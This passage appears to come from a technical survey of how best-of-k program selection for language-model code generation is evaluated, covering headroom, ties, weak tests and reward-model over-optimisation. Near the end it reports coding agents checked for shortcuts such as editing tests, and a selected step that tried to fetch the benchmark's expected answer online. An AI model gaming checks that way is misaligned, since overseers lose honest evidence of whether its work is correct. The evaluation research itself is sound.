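The formula works only if the selector ranks any two programs in the same order regardless of which other programs are in the draw. Reward models that score each program separately meet this condition, as does counting passes on a fixed set of tests. CodeT does not, because its score depends on how many programs in the draw behave alike. In the earlier squaring example, it ranked the two squaring programs, A and B, above the doubling program C. If the draw contains only A, C and D, CodeT picks C, which scores 4, over A, which scores 3. For CodeT, MBR-Exec and similar methods, an evaluator has to rerun the selector on many random draws and average the results.

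### Random choice and headroom

The random-choice baseline is the accuracy of picking one candidate at random. It equals c/n for each task and doesn't depend on k. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) calculates it from the same pool that all its selectors rank, so differences between pools can't affect the comparison. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that picking the program with the highest total log-probability, a rule that favours short programs, can be slightly worse than picking at random.

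The distance from random choice to pass@k is the *headroom*, the most that any selector could gain. Dividing the actual gain by the headroom shows how much of it the selector recovered:

share of headroom recovered = (Best-of-k − random choice) / (pass@k − random choice)

For the ten candidates with k = 3, the results are:

| Judging tests | Random choice | Best-of-3 | Pass@3 | Share of headroom |
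|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus tests | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 23% |
| Base tests | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.967 | 68% |

Both rows use the same programs, scores and picks. The selector looks about three times as good on the base tests because its top-ranked program, an F, passes them.

For a whole benchmark, the share should be calculated from average accuracies. Averaging the shares of single tasks fails because a task whose candidates are all correct or all wrong has no headroom, so the formula divides zero by zero. The share is also unstable when the headroom is small. If random choice reaches 95% and pass@k reaches 97%, a one-point change in the selector's accuracy moves the share by 50 percentage points.

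The same average gain can result from few or many changes, because programs a selector makes worse offset those it improves. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, counted both kinds of change on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. The model Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs per task in each of three runs, giving 2,888 sets. The baseline was the first program in each set, which on average is as good as a random pick. That program was correct in 72.3% of the sets, and at least one of the five was correct in 84.1%. In the table, "repaired" means the selector replaced a wrong first program with a correct one, and "spoiled" means the reverse.

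| Selector | Accuracy | Repaired | Spoiled | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 | 17% |
| Generated tests | 75.0% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Language model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 | 69% |

Generated tests and the same-family language model scored less than a point apart, a difference that Hu could not distinguish from chance. But the language model replaced a wrong first answer with a correct one in 199 sets and did the reverse in 98, while the generated tests rarely changed the outcome. A user whose first answer is already fairly reliable might therefore prefer the tests, despite their slightly lower average.

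### AceCoder's gains against two baselines

Another baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. This gives the program a user would get without sampling or selection. Greedy programs are often better than the average sample, because selection needs varied samples, and adding variety makes the average sample somewhat less accurate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

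Zeng and colleagues report both baselines for AceCoder's reward models, with programs sampled at temperature 1.0. The table below shows the HumanEval results, scored with the base tests, when AceCodeRM-7B, the smaller reward model, picks from 64 programs. The gains and shares are calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Model that wrote the programs | Greedy | Average | AceCodeRM-7B | Pass@64 | Gain over average | Gain over greedy | Share of headroom |
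|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-V0.3 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 71.3 | 87.2 | +34.2 | +34.7 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.9 | 61.7 | 81.7 | 93.9 | +20.0 | +12.8 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 91.5 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 98.2 | +4.9 | −0.6 | 40% |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for Mistral, but for Qwen it determines whether the selector appears to help. With Qwen, AceCodeRM-7B scored 4.9 points above random choice but 0.6 points (one task out of 164) below greedy decoding. On HumanEval+, it scored 5.3 points above random choice and again 0.6 points below greedy decoding.

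Zeng and colleagues consider a reward model effective only if it beats greedy decoding. This is a sensible test of whether to use the whole procedure, since generating one greedy program takes far less compute than generating 64 samples, but it doesn't measure well how accurately the reward model ranks programs. On Qwen's HumanEval samples, the ranking clearly carried some information, but nearly all of its benefit offset the lower quality of programs sampled at temperature 1.0. An evaluation that reports both baselines can separate these effects.

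The average must also be computed from the same pool of programs that the selector picks from. AceCoder's main table gives Llama's average on HumanEval as 61.7%, but the paper's comparison with other reward models lists 50.1% for the same model. One of those reward models, InternLM2-RM-8B, reached 57.9% when picking from 16 programs, which is better than random choice if the average is 50.1% but worse if it is 61.7%. Greedy decoding scored 68.9%, 11 points higher than InternLM2-RM-8B.

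### Fixing k in advance

Zeng and colleagues ran their selectors with k = 16, 32 and 64 candidates. One row of their table gives the difference from greedy decoding, using the best of the three results for each benchmark. For Mistral's programs on MBPP+, AceCodeRM-7B scored 52.4% with 16 candidates and 51.6% with either 32 or 64. Greedy decoding scored 41.3%, so the 11.1-point gain in that row comes from k = 16. The HumanEval gain in the same row comes from k = 64.

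The effect is larger on the hard tasks of BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose programs must call a wide range of software libraries. In the version where the model completes a partly written function, selecting among Mistral's programs with AceCodeRM-7B scored 10.1%, 8.8% and 6.8% as the number of candidates rose from 16 to 64. Greedy decoding scored 6.1%, so the gain was about 4 points with 16 candidates and less than 1 point with 64.

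Reporting the best result across several values of k overstates the gain even if k has no real effect, because the highest result tends to be the one whose random error raised it most. If three settings had the same true accuracy and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the three would exceed the true value by about 1.7 points on average. Results from overlapping sets of candidates are not independent, so the excess would usually be smaller but still positive. A user also has to choose k before knowing which programs are correct. Evaluators should therefore fix k in advance, or choose it on separate tasks, and use the same value for every benchmark and selector.

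### Curves over k

Reporting accuracy at several values of k is useful as long as all of them appear. The curve can bend downwards, as it does for the ten candidates:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k, plus tests | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Pass@k, plus tests | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-k, base tests | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

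With k = 10, the draw always includes the top-ranked program, an F, so the selector picks it. This program passes the base tests but fails the plus tests. As k grows, fewer draws leave it out, so accuracy by the plus tests falls to zero while accuracy by the base tests rises to one. Such extremes are normal on a single task. A decline across a whole benchmark would mean that the selector tends to give its highest scores to wrong programs.

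AceCoder's results may show selection getting worse as candidates are added. On Llama's programs for MBPP+, the accuracy of AceCodeRM-7B fell from 64.3% with 16 candidates to 62.4% with 32 and 61.9% with 64. The total drop is nine tasks out of 378, so it could be due to chance. Pass@k can only rise with k in a fixed pool, so the share of headroom recovered shrinks even when a selector's accuracy stays level.

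Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, calculated their curves from fixed pools of 50 programs per task, using the exact average over draws for each number of candidates k, so differences along a curve come from the number of candidates and not from a new set of samples. On MBPP+, the selector kept the programs that passed the base tests and took the one with the highest mean log-probability, which was then scored on the plus tests. With programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, selection reached 83% of its eventual gain with four candidates and 93% with eight.

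The right-hand end of any such curve is less reliable than the rest, because when k equals n only one draw is possible and the estimator is no better than a single trial. Sampling about twice as many solutions as the largest k avoids this, as Hosseini and colleagues did with 128 solutions for Best-of-64. AceCoder's results probably come from one draw per task at every k, because each HumanEval percentage for its selectors corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 164. Averages over many draws would usually fall between these values.

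### Ties and duplicates

The Best-of-k formula assumes that no two programs have the same score, but selectors that count passed tests produce many ties. The fair score for a tie is the expected result of picking one of the tied programs at random, which is the share of them that are correct. Chen, Hong and colleagues scored the groups that B4 selected in this way. The Best-of-k formula can handle ties the same way if each tied program's correctness value, normally 0 or 1, becomes the share of correct programs in its tie.

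Suppose a selector runs only the base tests on the ten candidates. The four Cs and two Fs then tie for first place, and the four Xs tie below them. With k = 3, the draw includes at least one C or F with probability 0.967, and a random pick among those present is a C two times out of three. The expected accuracy by the plus tests is therefore 0.967 × 2/3 = 0.644. If the evaluator always put the Cs first, the selector would appear to reach 0.833, the same as a perfect selector. If the Fs came first, it would reach only 0.433. Giving credit whenever any tied program is correct means using the plus tests to break the tie.

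This mistake is easy to make. In Python, sorting pairs of score and test result in descending order puts the passing programs first within each tie. Another common rule is to keep the tied program that comes first in the file. *DOCE* (2024), a study of selectors that run code, does this by taking the smallest index. This rule is harmless if the file lists the samples in the order the model wrote them, although it gives one random outcome where an exact average is available. It can distort the result if an earlier step has sorted the programs. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), on recommender systems, discusses the same problem and lists alternatives that do not depend on input order, including the exact average.

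*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which combines forecasts from several language models, also calculates the exact average and points out that another tie-breaking rule can do better only by choosing better-than-average candidates. Such a rule is part of the selector, so when Galanti and colleagues use log-probability to choose among programs that pass the visible tests, the gain comes from both the tests and the log-probability.

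Ties that mix correct and wrong programs can be rare. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examined 465 sets of three programs in which several tied for the highest score on public tests. The tied programs were all correct in 426 sets and all wrong in 26, so the tie-breaking rule could change the result in only 13. Before selection, 81 of the sets had contained both correct and wrong programs, so in 68 of them the public tests had already determined whether the selected program would be correct. Weaker tests or more candidates could leave many more mixed ties.

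Exact duplicates always tie, but they are also all correct or all wrong, so these ties do no harm. Removing duplicates before the calculation is harmful because it changes the baseline. If the four Cs in the example were identical and the evaluator kept only one, a random pick would be right 1 time in 7 instead of 4 in 10. Orlanski and colleagues score each distinct program once to save time, then weight it by the number of copies.

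### Tasks that no candidate solves

Random choice, the selector and pass@k all score zero on a task if its pool contains no correct program. In an experiment by Galanti and colleagues with 500 programs per task, 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct program, so even a perfect selector could have solved at most 43%.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks on which every candidate is correct or every candidate is wrong, since no selector can make a difference on them. This makes the gain in points look larger. If 40 of 100 tasks have mixed candidates and a selector gains 20 points on those, it gains 8 points on the full benchmark. The share of headroom recovered is the same either way, because the omitted tasks add nothing to the gain or the headroom. Results on mixed tasks only, such as those that Chen, Hong and colleagues report for B4, are useful for comparing selectors, but they don't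 measure the improvement a user would see.

A task can also look unsolvable because of a fault in the evaluation. When Galanti and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on LiveCodeBench, only about a quarter of its answers contained a code block in the format their software required, and answers without one never passed. On 93 of the 175 tasks, the full-precision version of the model produced no correctly formatted answer in 50 attempts. On BigCodeBench, a better method of extracting the code from the same answers raised the average pass rate from 9.2% to 26.7%. Faults like these lower pass@k and every other figure, and they may affect some models more than others.

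The remaining loss can come from the tests or from the rule that combines their results. To separate the two, Galanti and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an ideal selector that knows which pattern of passed and failed tests is best but can't tell apart programs with the same pattern. With 500 programs per task and generated tests, CodeT fell 4.3 to 7.7 points short of this selector, depending on the benchmark, which is the most a better rule could recover. The ideal selector fell 5.4 to 18.6 points short of pass@500, and only better tests could close that gap. The gap was largest on benchmarks such as BigCodeBench, where many correct and wrong programs gave identical results on all the generated tests.

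### Cost per task

Picking from 64 candidates requires writing 64 programs and then scoring or running them. Despite this extra computation, selecting among Qwen's programs with AceCodeRM-7B solved one fewer HumanEval task than greedy decoding. A reported gain should therefore include the time, energy or money spent per task, including that spent writing the candidates and any generated tests.

The number of candidates alone is a poor measure of the time and energy needed to generate them. A processor can generate several programs in parallel while reading the model's weights from memory only once per step, so eight attempts can take less than eight times as long as one. Galanti and colleagues found that eight attempts with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on MBPP+ took 73% longer than one. With eight attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.8%, about the same as a single attempt from the 32-billion-parameter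 model (77.9%), and used roughly half the time and energy. On BigCodeBench, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% with eight attempts, compared with 56.6% for one attempt from the 32-billion-parameter model, but needed more time and energy.

These ratios also depend on the hardware. Four attempts from a heavily compressed version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model were slower than one attempt from the uncompressed model on an Apple M3 Max computer, but about 1.6 times as fast on an M5 Pro.

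An extra selection step may take a lot of compute without solving more tasks. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, using public tests to choose among three programs per task solved 453 of 500 tasks. Also asking a language model to judge the ties solved 452.

### Other uses of the name pass@k

Some papers use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one correct program is among the top k of a ranked pool. Sun and colleagues use it this way for ACES, as do Lyu and colleagues, who have in mind a user willing to check a few programs. To compute pass@k for CodeT, Chen, Zhang and colleagues take one program from each of the k highest-scoring groups. In the ten-candidate example, the top three programs are F, C and C, so pass@3 in the ranked sense is 1 by the plus tests. In the usual sense it is 0.833, and Best-of-3 accuracy is 0.50. Lyu and colleagues report that their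 ranking raised ChatGPT's pass@1 on CodeContests from 2.9% to 7.3%, where the higher figure is the accuracy of one program picked from 200. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) uses "rank-score@k" for Best-of-k accuracy.

A more serious error is to apply the pass@k formula to test cases instead of programs. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against setting n to the number of tests and c to the number that one program passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests would then have a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 would have a pass@5 of 1, although both programs are wrong and each passes 40% of its tests. The formula is meant for separate attempts at a task, where one success is enough, but a correct program has to pass every test.

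Jiang and colleagues simulated three invented coding agents, which scored 0.96 to 0.98 with the faulty calculation and 0.00 to 0.12 with the correct one. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how many published benchmarks contain it. Even without the formula, the share of tests passed can be far from the share of tasks solved. When the same researchers tried a coding agent on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, it passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

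## What goes wrong when weak tests judge the choice

Weak judging tests accept some wrong programs, and a selector can pick those programs more often than random choice would. The tests then overstate the gain from selection and can even rank two selectors in the wrong order.

### How false positives inflate the gain

Suppose that a selector runs the base tests on each sample in turn and returns the first program that passes. On a given task, each sample is correct with probability p and a false positive with probability f. If every correct program passes the base tests, a sample passes with probability p + f, and at least one of k samples passes with probability

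reported accuracy = 1 − (1 − p − f)ᵏ

An evaluator who also judges the result with the base tests will report this figure, because whatever the selector returns has already passed them. The true accuracy is lower. The selector returns a correct program on attempt i if the first i − 1 samples all fail and sample i is correct, which has probability (1 − p − f)^(i−1) × p. Adding up these probabilities over k attempts gives

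true accuracy = p / (p + f) × [1 − (1 − p − f)ᵏ]

As k grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the true accuracy approaches p / (p + f), the share of passing programs that are correct. Drawing more samples raises the chance that some program passes without making a passing program more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds for a selector that picks at random among all passing candidates, provided the samples for a task are independent.

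The table shows the result for p = 0.3 and f = 0.1. The last row gives the accuracy of a perfect selector, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Number of samples k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reported by the base tests | 40.0% | 64.0% | 92.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 30.0% | 48.0% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 75% |
| True accuracy of a perfect selector | 30.0% | 51.0% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 100% |

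With ten samples, the selector appears to gain 59.4 points over a single sample, but the true gain is 44.5 points. The base tests overstate accuracy by 10 points even without selection, and by 25 points with it.

The false positives do little harm when there are few samples. The selector is only 3 points behind a perfect one with two samples, but 23 points behind with ten. Iyengar also proves that false positives can lower such a selector's accuracy by at most k × f. An evaluation with few candidates may therefore not reveal the ceiling that a larger one would reach.

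On a benchmark, p and f vary by task, and the ceiling is the average of p / (p + f) over all tasks. The worst tasks are ones where the model never writes a correct program but occasionally writes a false positive. With enough samples, such a task counts as solved on the base tests, although its true accuracy is zero.

### How two selectors can change places

The ten candidates from the earlier example include four correct programs (C), two that pass only the base tests (F) and four that fail both suites (X). Selector A picks at random among the sampled candidates that pass the base tests. Selector B ranks the Cs first, then the Xs, then the Fs. With k = 3, they score as follows:

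| Selector | Base tests | Plus tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| A | 0.967 | 0.644 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Of the 120 possible draws, 100 contain at least one C, which B picks. The other 20 contain only Xs and Fs. Since there are only two Fs, each of these draws includes an X, so B picks an X, which fails both suites. B's score is therefore 100/120 = 0.833 on either suite. A leads by 13 points on the base tests, but B leads by 19 on the plus tests.

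B's scores could arise in practice, even though its preference for an X over an F may seem contrived, since a program with a subtle bug is usually more useful than one that fails on ordinary inputs. A selector with stricter tests of its own would get the same scores if it returned nothing when no candidate passed them. It would lose points on the base tests for not returning a wrong program. If it returned an F in those cases instead, its base-test score would rise to 0.967, the same as A's, while its true accuracy would still be 19 points higher than A's.

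If every correct program passes the base tests, the two scores of any selector are related by

accuracy by base tests = accuracy by plus tests + share of picks that are false positives

Selector A picks an F in 32.2% of the draws and B never does, which is enough to reverse a true difference of 18.9 points. A lead on the base tests is real only if it exceeds the difference in how often the two selectors pick false positives. The base tests can't measure that difference, so an evaluator needs a stronger suite to check whether the order is right.

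### Selectors that share the judge's blind spots

Selector A recovers all of the headroom on the base tests because it selects with the same tests used to score it. A selector with different tests can have a similar advantage if those tests miss the same bugs. Suppose a selector keeps every correct program, rejects every program that fails the base tests, and keeps a share g of the false positives. Its true accuracy approaches p / (p + g × f). With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the limit is 75% if it keeps all the false positives, 86% if it keeps half of them, and 100% if it keeps none. Accuracy measured on the base tests is 100% in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether a selector catches the bugs those tests miss.

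Catching those bugs can lower the reported score when there are few candidates. With two samples, the selector that keeps every false positive scores 64% on the base tests, while the one that keeps none scores 51% because it more often has no program left to return. Their true accuracies are 48% and 51%, respectively. The less accurate selector scores higher on the base tests because its checks miss the same bugs.

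Generated tests are likely to miss some errors in the programs they check, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. *Verification Trap* (2026) tested this by falsely stating in HumanEval+ and MBPP tasks that the input list was already sorted. A program that relies on this statement fails on unsorted lists, so a useful test suite should include some. After reading the false statement, models of every size tried included unsorted lists in a smaller share of their tests on both benchmarks. An irrelevant statement did not have this effect. Because the mistake was planted, the experiment doesn't show how often models make such mistakes unprompted.

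Asking more checkers of the same kind may not help either. Iyengar found that, of eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems, at least six accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. On a science benchmark where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change improved the selected answers by up to 4.8 points.

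A reward model doesn't run tests, but one trained on test results, like AceCoder's, inherits the gaps in those tests and ranks some wrong programs too high. If the judging tests have similar gaps, they count those programs as correct. This can happen even if the reward model wasn't trained on the judging tests.

Orlanski and colleagues found that reward models overrate nearly correct programs. Many of these programs will also pass a short test suite, so overrating them lowers a reward model's score less on the base tests than it would on the plus tests.

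### Weak models with unlimited attempts

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling p / (p + f) for real models by selecting programs with the base tests and judging them with the plus tests. They collected at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, from models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. They then calculated what share of the programs that passed the base tests also passed the plus tests. This share estimates the accuracy a model would reach if it kept sampling until a program passed the base tests.

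On both benchmarks, weaker models had a larger share of false positives among their passing programs. This share fell almost linearly as single-sample accuracy rose, across several model families including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models. Weaker models therefore have lower accuracy with a single sample and also a lower maximum accuracy when the tests choose among many samples.

For some models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so they couldn't match it however many samples they drew. In the numerical example above, a model with a ceiling of 75% would never match one that was right 80% of the time on its first attempt. But measured by the base tests, the weaker model would appear to overtake the stronger one, with an accuracy of nearly 100% after ten samples.

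The effect came mostly from tasks with poor base tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the base tests were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks than on the full set.

The estimate leaves out tasks for which a model produced no passing program. Command Light, one of the weakest models, had many such tasks even after 1,000 samples per task. These are presumably its hardest tasks, so leaving them out probably makes weak models look better than they are. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the extreme cases, in which either all or none of any passing programs on these tasks would be correct.

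Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives, five from each benchmark, to see what kinds of bugs the base tests had missed. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the base tests contained only whole numbers. Another sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped repeated words. A third was correct but so slow on large inputs that it exceeded the time limit. Not every case was a clear error. One program stopped with an error message when it received an empty list, where the plus tests required an empty list back, and they note that the benchmarks are often ambiguous about such inputs.

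### When a wrong program has a cost

Sampling until a program passes never lowers true accuracy, which, according to the formula, rises with k and then levels off. But a wrong program that appears to work may leave a user worse off than no program, because the bug may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If no program passed within k attempts, the result counted as 0. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the 200 samples for each HumanEval task. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning a user would do better not to use the model at all.

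The result depends on later attempts returning a larger share of false positives. The share rises because a model solves most easy tasks within a few attempts and then stops working on them, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where correct programs are rare. The samples themselves don't get worse, since each is drawn in the same way.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two task types, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that a sample is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the chance of returning a correct program is 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13 = 55.9%. The later columns follow in the same way from the tasks that are still unsolved:

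| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it returns a correct program | 55.9% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Chance that it returns a false positive | 11.0% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| False positives among programs returned | 16% | 42% | 58% | 62% |

After the first attempt, easy tasks make up only 17% of the remaining tasks. The tests are equally lenient on both types of task, so the rising share of false positives comes entirely from this change in the mix of tasks.

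Another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of a correct program exceeds the chance of a false positive multiplied by its harm, measured relative to the value of a correct program. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the second attempt is still worthwhile (an 8.5% chance of a correct program against a 6.1% chance of a false positive), but the third is not. If it does twice as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it does more than about 5.1 times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good. If false positives do no harm, it is best to continue indefinitely, and the true accuracy rises from 55.9% towards 71.6%, while accuracy measured by the base tests would rise from 66.9% to 100%.

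Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the best number of attempts varied between models. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. When the penalty for a false positive was low, the Code Llama and Command models could therefore make many more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains.

### How far the results carry over

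These calculations assume how much harm a false positive does, and the study has no data on the actual harm. A bug in a security-critical program may do far more than four times as much harm as a correct program does good, while a bug in a throwaway script may do almost none. The finding that five attempts are enough therefore applies only to users with a similar ratio of harm to benefit. Much stronger models have appeared since the study, so its measured ceilings do not describe current models, although the formula still applies to them.

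Iyengar reanalysed the released samples and measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass the base tests. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this false-positive rate rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ten models on MBPP showed the same pattern. This seems to contradict the original finding, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of *passing* programs that are wrong.

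Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 85% of the time. Of the weaker model's samples, 90% × 1.5% = 1.35% are false positives, which is 12% of those that pass. For the stronger model, 15% × 31% = 4.65% are false positives, but this is only 5% of those that pass. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to detect. An evaluator who has measured the false-positive rate for one model therefore can't reuse it for another.

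The experiment also used human-written tests that rejected no correct programs. To ensure this, Stroebl and colleagues removed 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the plus tests but failed the base tests. They report that keeping these tasks would have made little difference. They removed another 28 MBPP tasks because faults in the checking software appeared to reject correct programs. They did not test selection with generated tests, which often contain wrong expected outputs.

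False negatives can be much more common than false positives in some test suites. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for rebuilding old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects that the benchmark's developers found in their own checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. The count may understate false positives, because people have no reason to look for a fault when a program passes.

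If tests accept some wrong programs, false negatives lower the ceiling as well. Stroebl and colleagues argue that false negatives matter less, because a model can keep sampling until a correct program passes, but this holds only if the tests never accept a wrong program. When a correct program passes with probability t, the ceiling becomes t × p / (t × p + f). In the example with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, tests that reject half of all correct programs lower it from 75% to 60%.

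### Over-optimising a reward model

Adding candidates can't reduce the true accuracy of a selector that picks at random among passing programs, but it can reduce the accuracy of one that picks the highest-scoring program. As the number of candidates, k, grows, the highest-score selector picks from a narrower range at the top of the scores, so its accuracy depends more on how reliable the highest scores are. If many of those scores belong to wrong programs, accuracy falls as candidates are added, even though the average score of the picks keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

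Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on written answers to general requests. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to pick the best of n answers, and scored the picks with the gold model. The gold score first rose with n and then fell. It followed the formula

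gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from ordinary samples, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Since d grows slowly, from 1.18 at n = 10 to 2.43 at n = 1,000, the decline may not appear until n is large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores.

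Whether accuracy falls depends on the kind of errors in the scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which each score is the true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a high score still indicates good quality, and selection keeps improving. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and accuracy eventually returns to that of random choice. It can fall even lower if scores are noisier for bad answers than for good ones, because the highest scores then tend to go to bad answers.

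They also tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks, using public sets of 32 answers per task. In six of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers to a task were less accurate on average than the whole set. All six were on MBPP+, the only programming benchmark of the five. The table shows the four clearest cases and how much accuracy fell between the best number of candidates and 32.

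| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Loss at 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

A best number of samples of 1 means that using the reward model to choose from any larger number was worse than choosing at random. These reward models ranked MBPP+ programs poorly overall, so most of these cases reflect generally poor ranking rather than errors only among the top-scored programs. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations almost as well as the researchers' own measure of the top scores.

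The outcome also depended on which model had written the programs. Eurus-7B's four top picks were 13.0 points more accurate than average for programs from Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for programs from Claude 3 Haiku. Testing a reward model on one model's programs therefore doesn't show that it is safe to use on another's.

The wrong programs with the highest scores tended to look well finished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function and an explanation outside the code. Stroebl and colleagues instead compared wrong programs with correct ones, among programs that had passed the base tests. They found that the false positives followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less well than the correct programs did. Together, the results suggest that style may help to spot false positives after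 testing, but can mislead a reward model when no tests have been run.

One remedy is to limit the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half the data to choose the limit and the other half to test it. In the six problem cases, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Another remedy is to combine several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this only reduces the problem and makes scoring take more computation.

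Accuracy with few candidates is a poor guide to where the limit on candidates should be. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy with many candidates generally can't be predicted from accuracy with few, whether the selector takes the highest-scoring answer or accepts the first one above a threshold. Experiments on two mathematics benchmarks supported this. Accuracy that is still rising at 16 candidates may therefore start to fall before 64, so an evaluator has to measure it at the number of candidates that users will have.

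Selection does not always favour programs that exploit the checks. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studied coding agents for which a language model chose among several possible next steps, and looked for deliberate shortcuts such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It found few with or without selection, and no significant increase in any setting. In one task, the selector chose a step that tried to reach the benchmark's online code repository, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. The check covered only deliberate shortcuts, so a program with an honest mistake that the tests missed would have counted as a legitimate solution.

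## Using HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the judge

An evaluator who suspects that weak tests have inflated a selector's gain can rejudge the same picks with the tests from HumanEval+ or MBPP+. Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ with EvalPlus, software that generates new inputs for a task and uses a reference solution to compute the correct outputs. The same project later released MBPP+.

### How EvalPlus adds tests

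EvalPlus starts from a task's reference solution and base tests. It prompts ChatGPT with the solution and a few of the existing inputs to generate difficult new ones. Three such prompts give about 30 new inputs per task, called seeds. A language model is useful for this step because some tasks require inputs, such as palindromes, that a random generator would hardly ever produce. But using ChatGPT to generate a thousand inputs per task would be slow and expensive, so a simpler procedure produces the rest.

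This procedure, type-aware mutation, picks an input at random and changes it slightly according to its data type. A whole number goes up or down by 1. A list may lose an item, repeat one, or have a slightly altered item added or substituted, so [6, 8, 1] could become [6, 8] or [6, 9, 1]. Each valid new input joins the pool, where the procedure can pick it and change it again. Liu and colleagues ran this for up to an hour per task to add 1,000 inputs.

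Some of the new inputs are invalid for the task, so a correct program could fail on them. To remove these inputs, Liu and colleagues wrote *input contracts* for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. A contract is a condition that every input must meet, such as n > 0.

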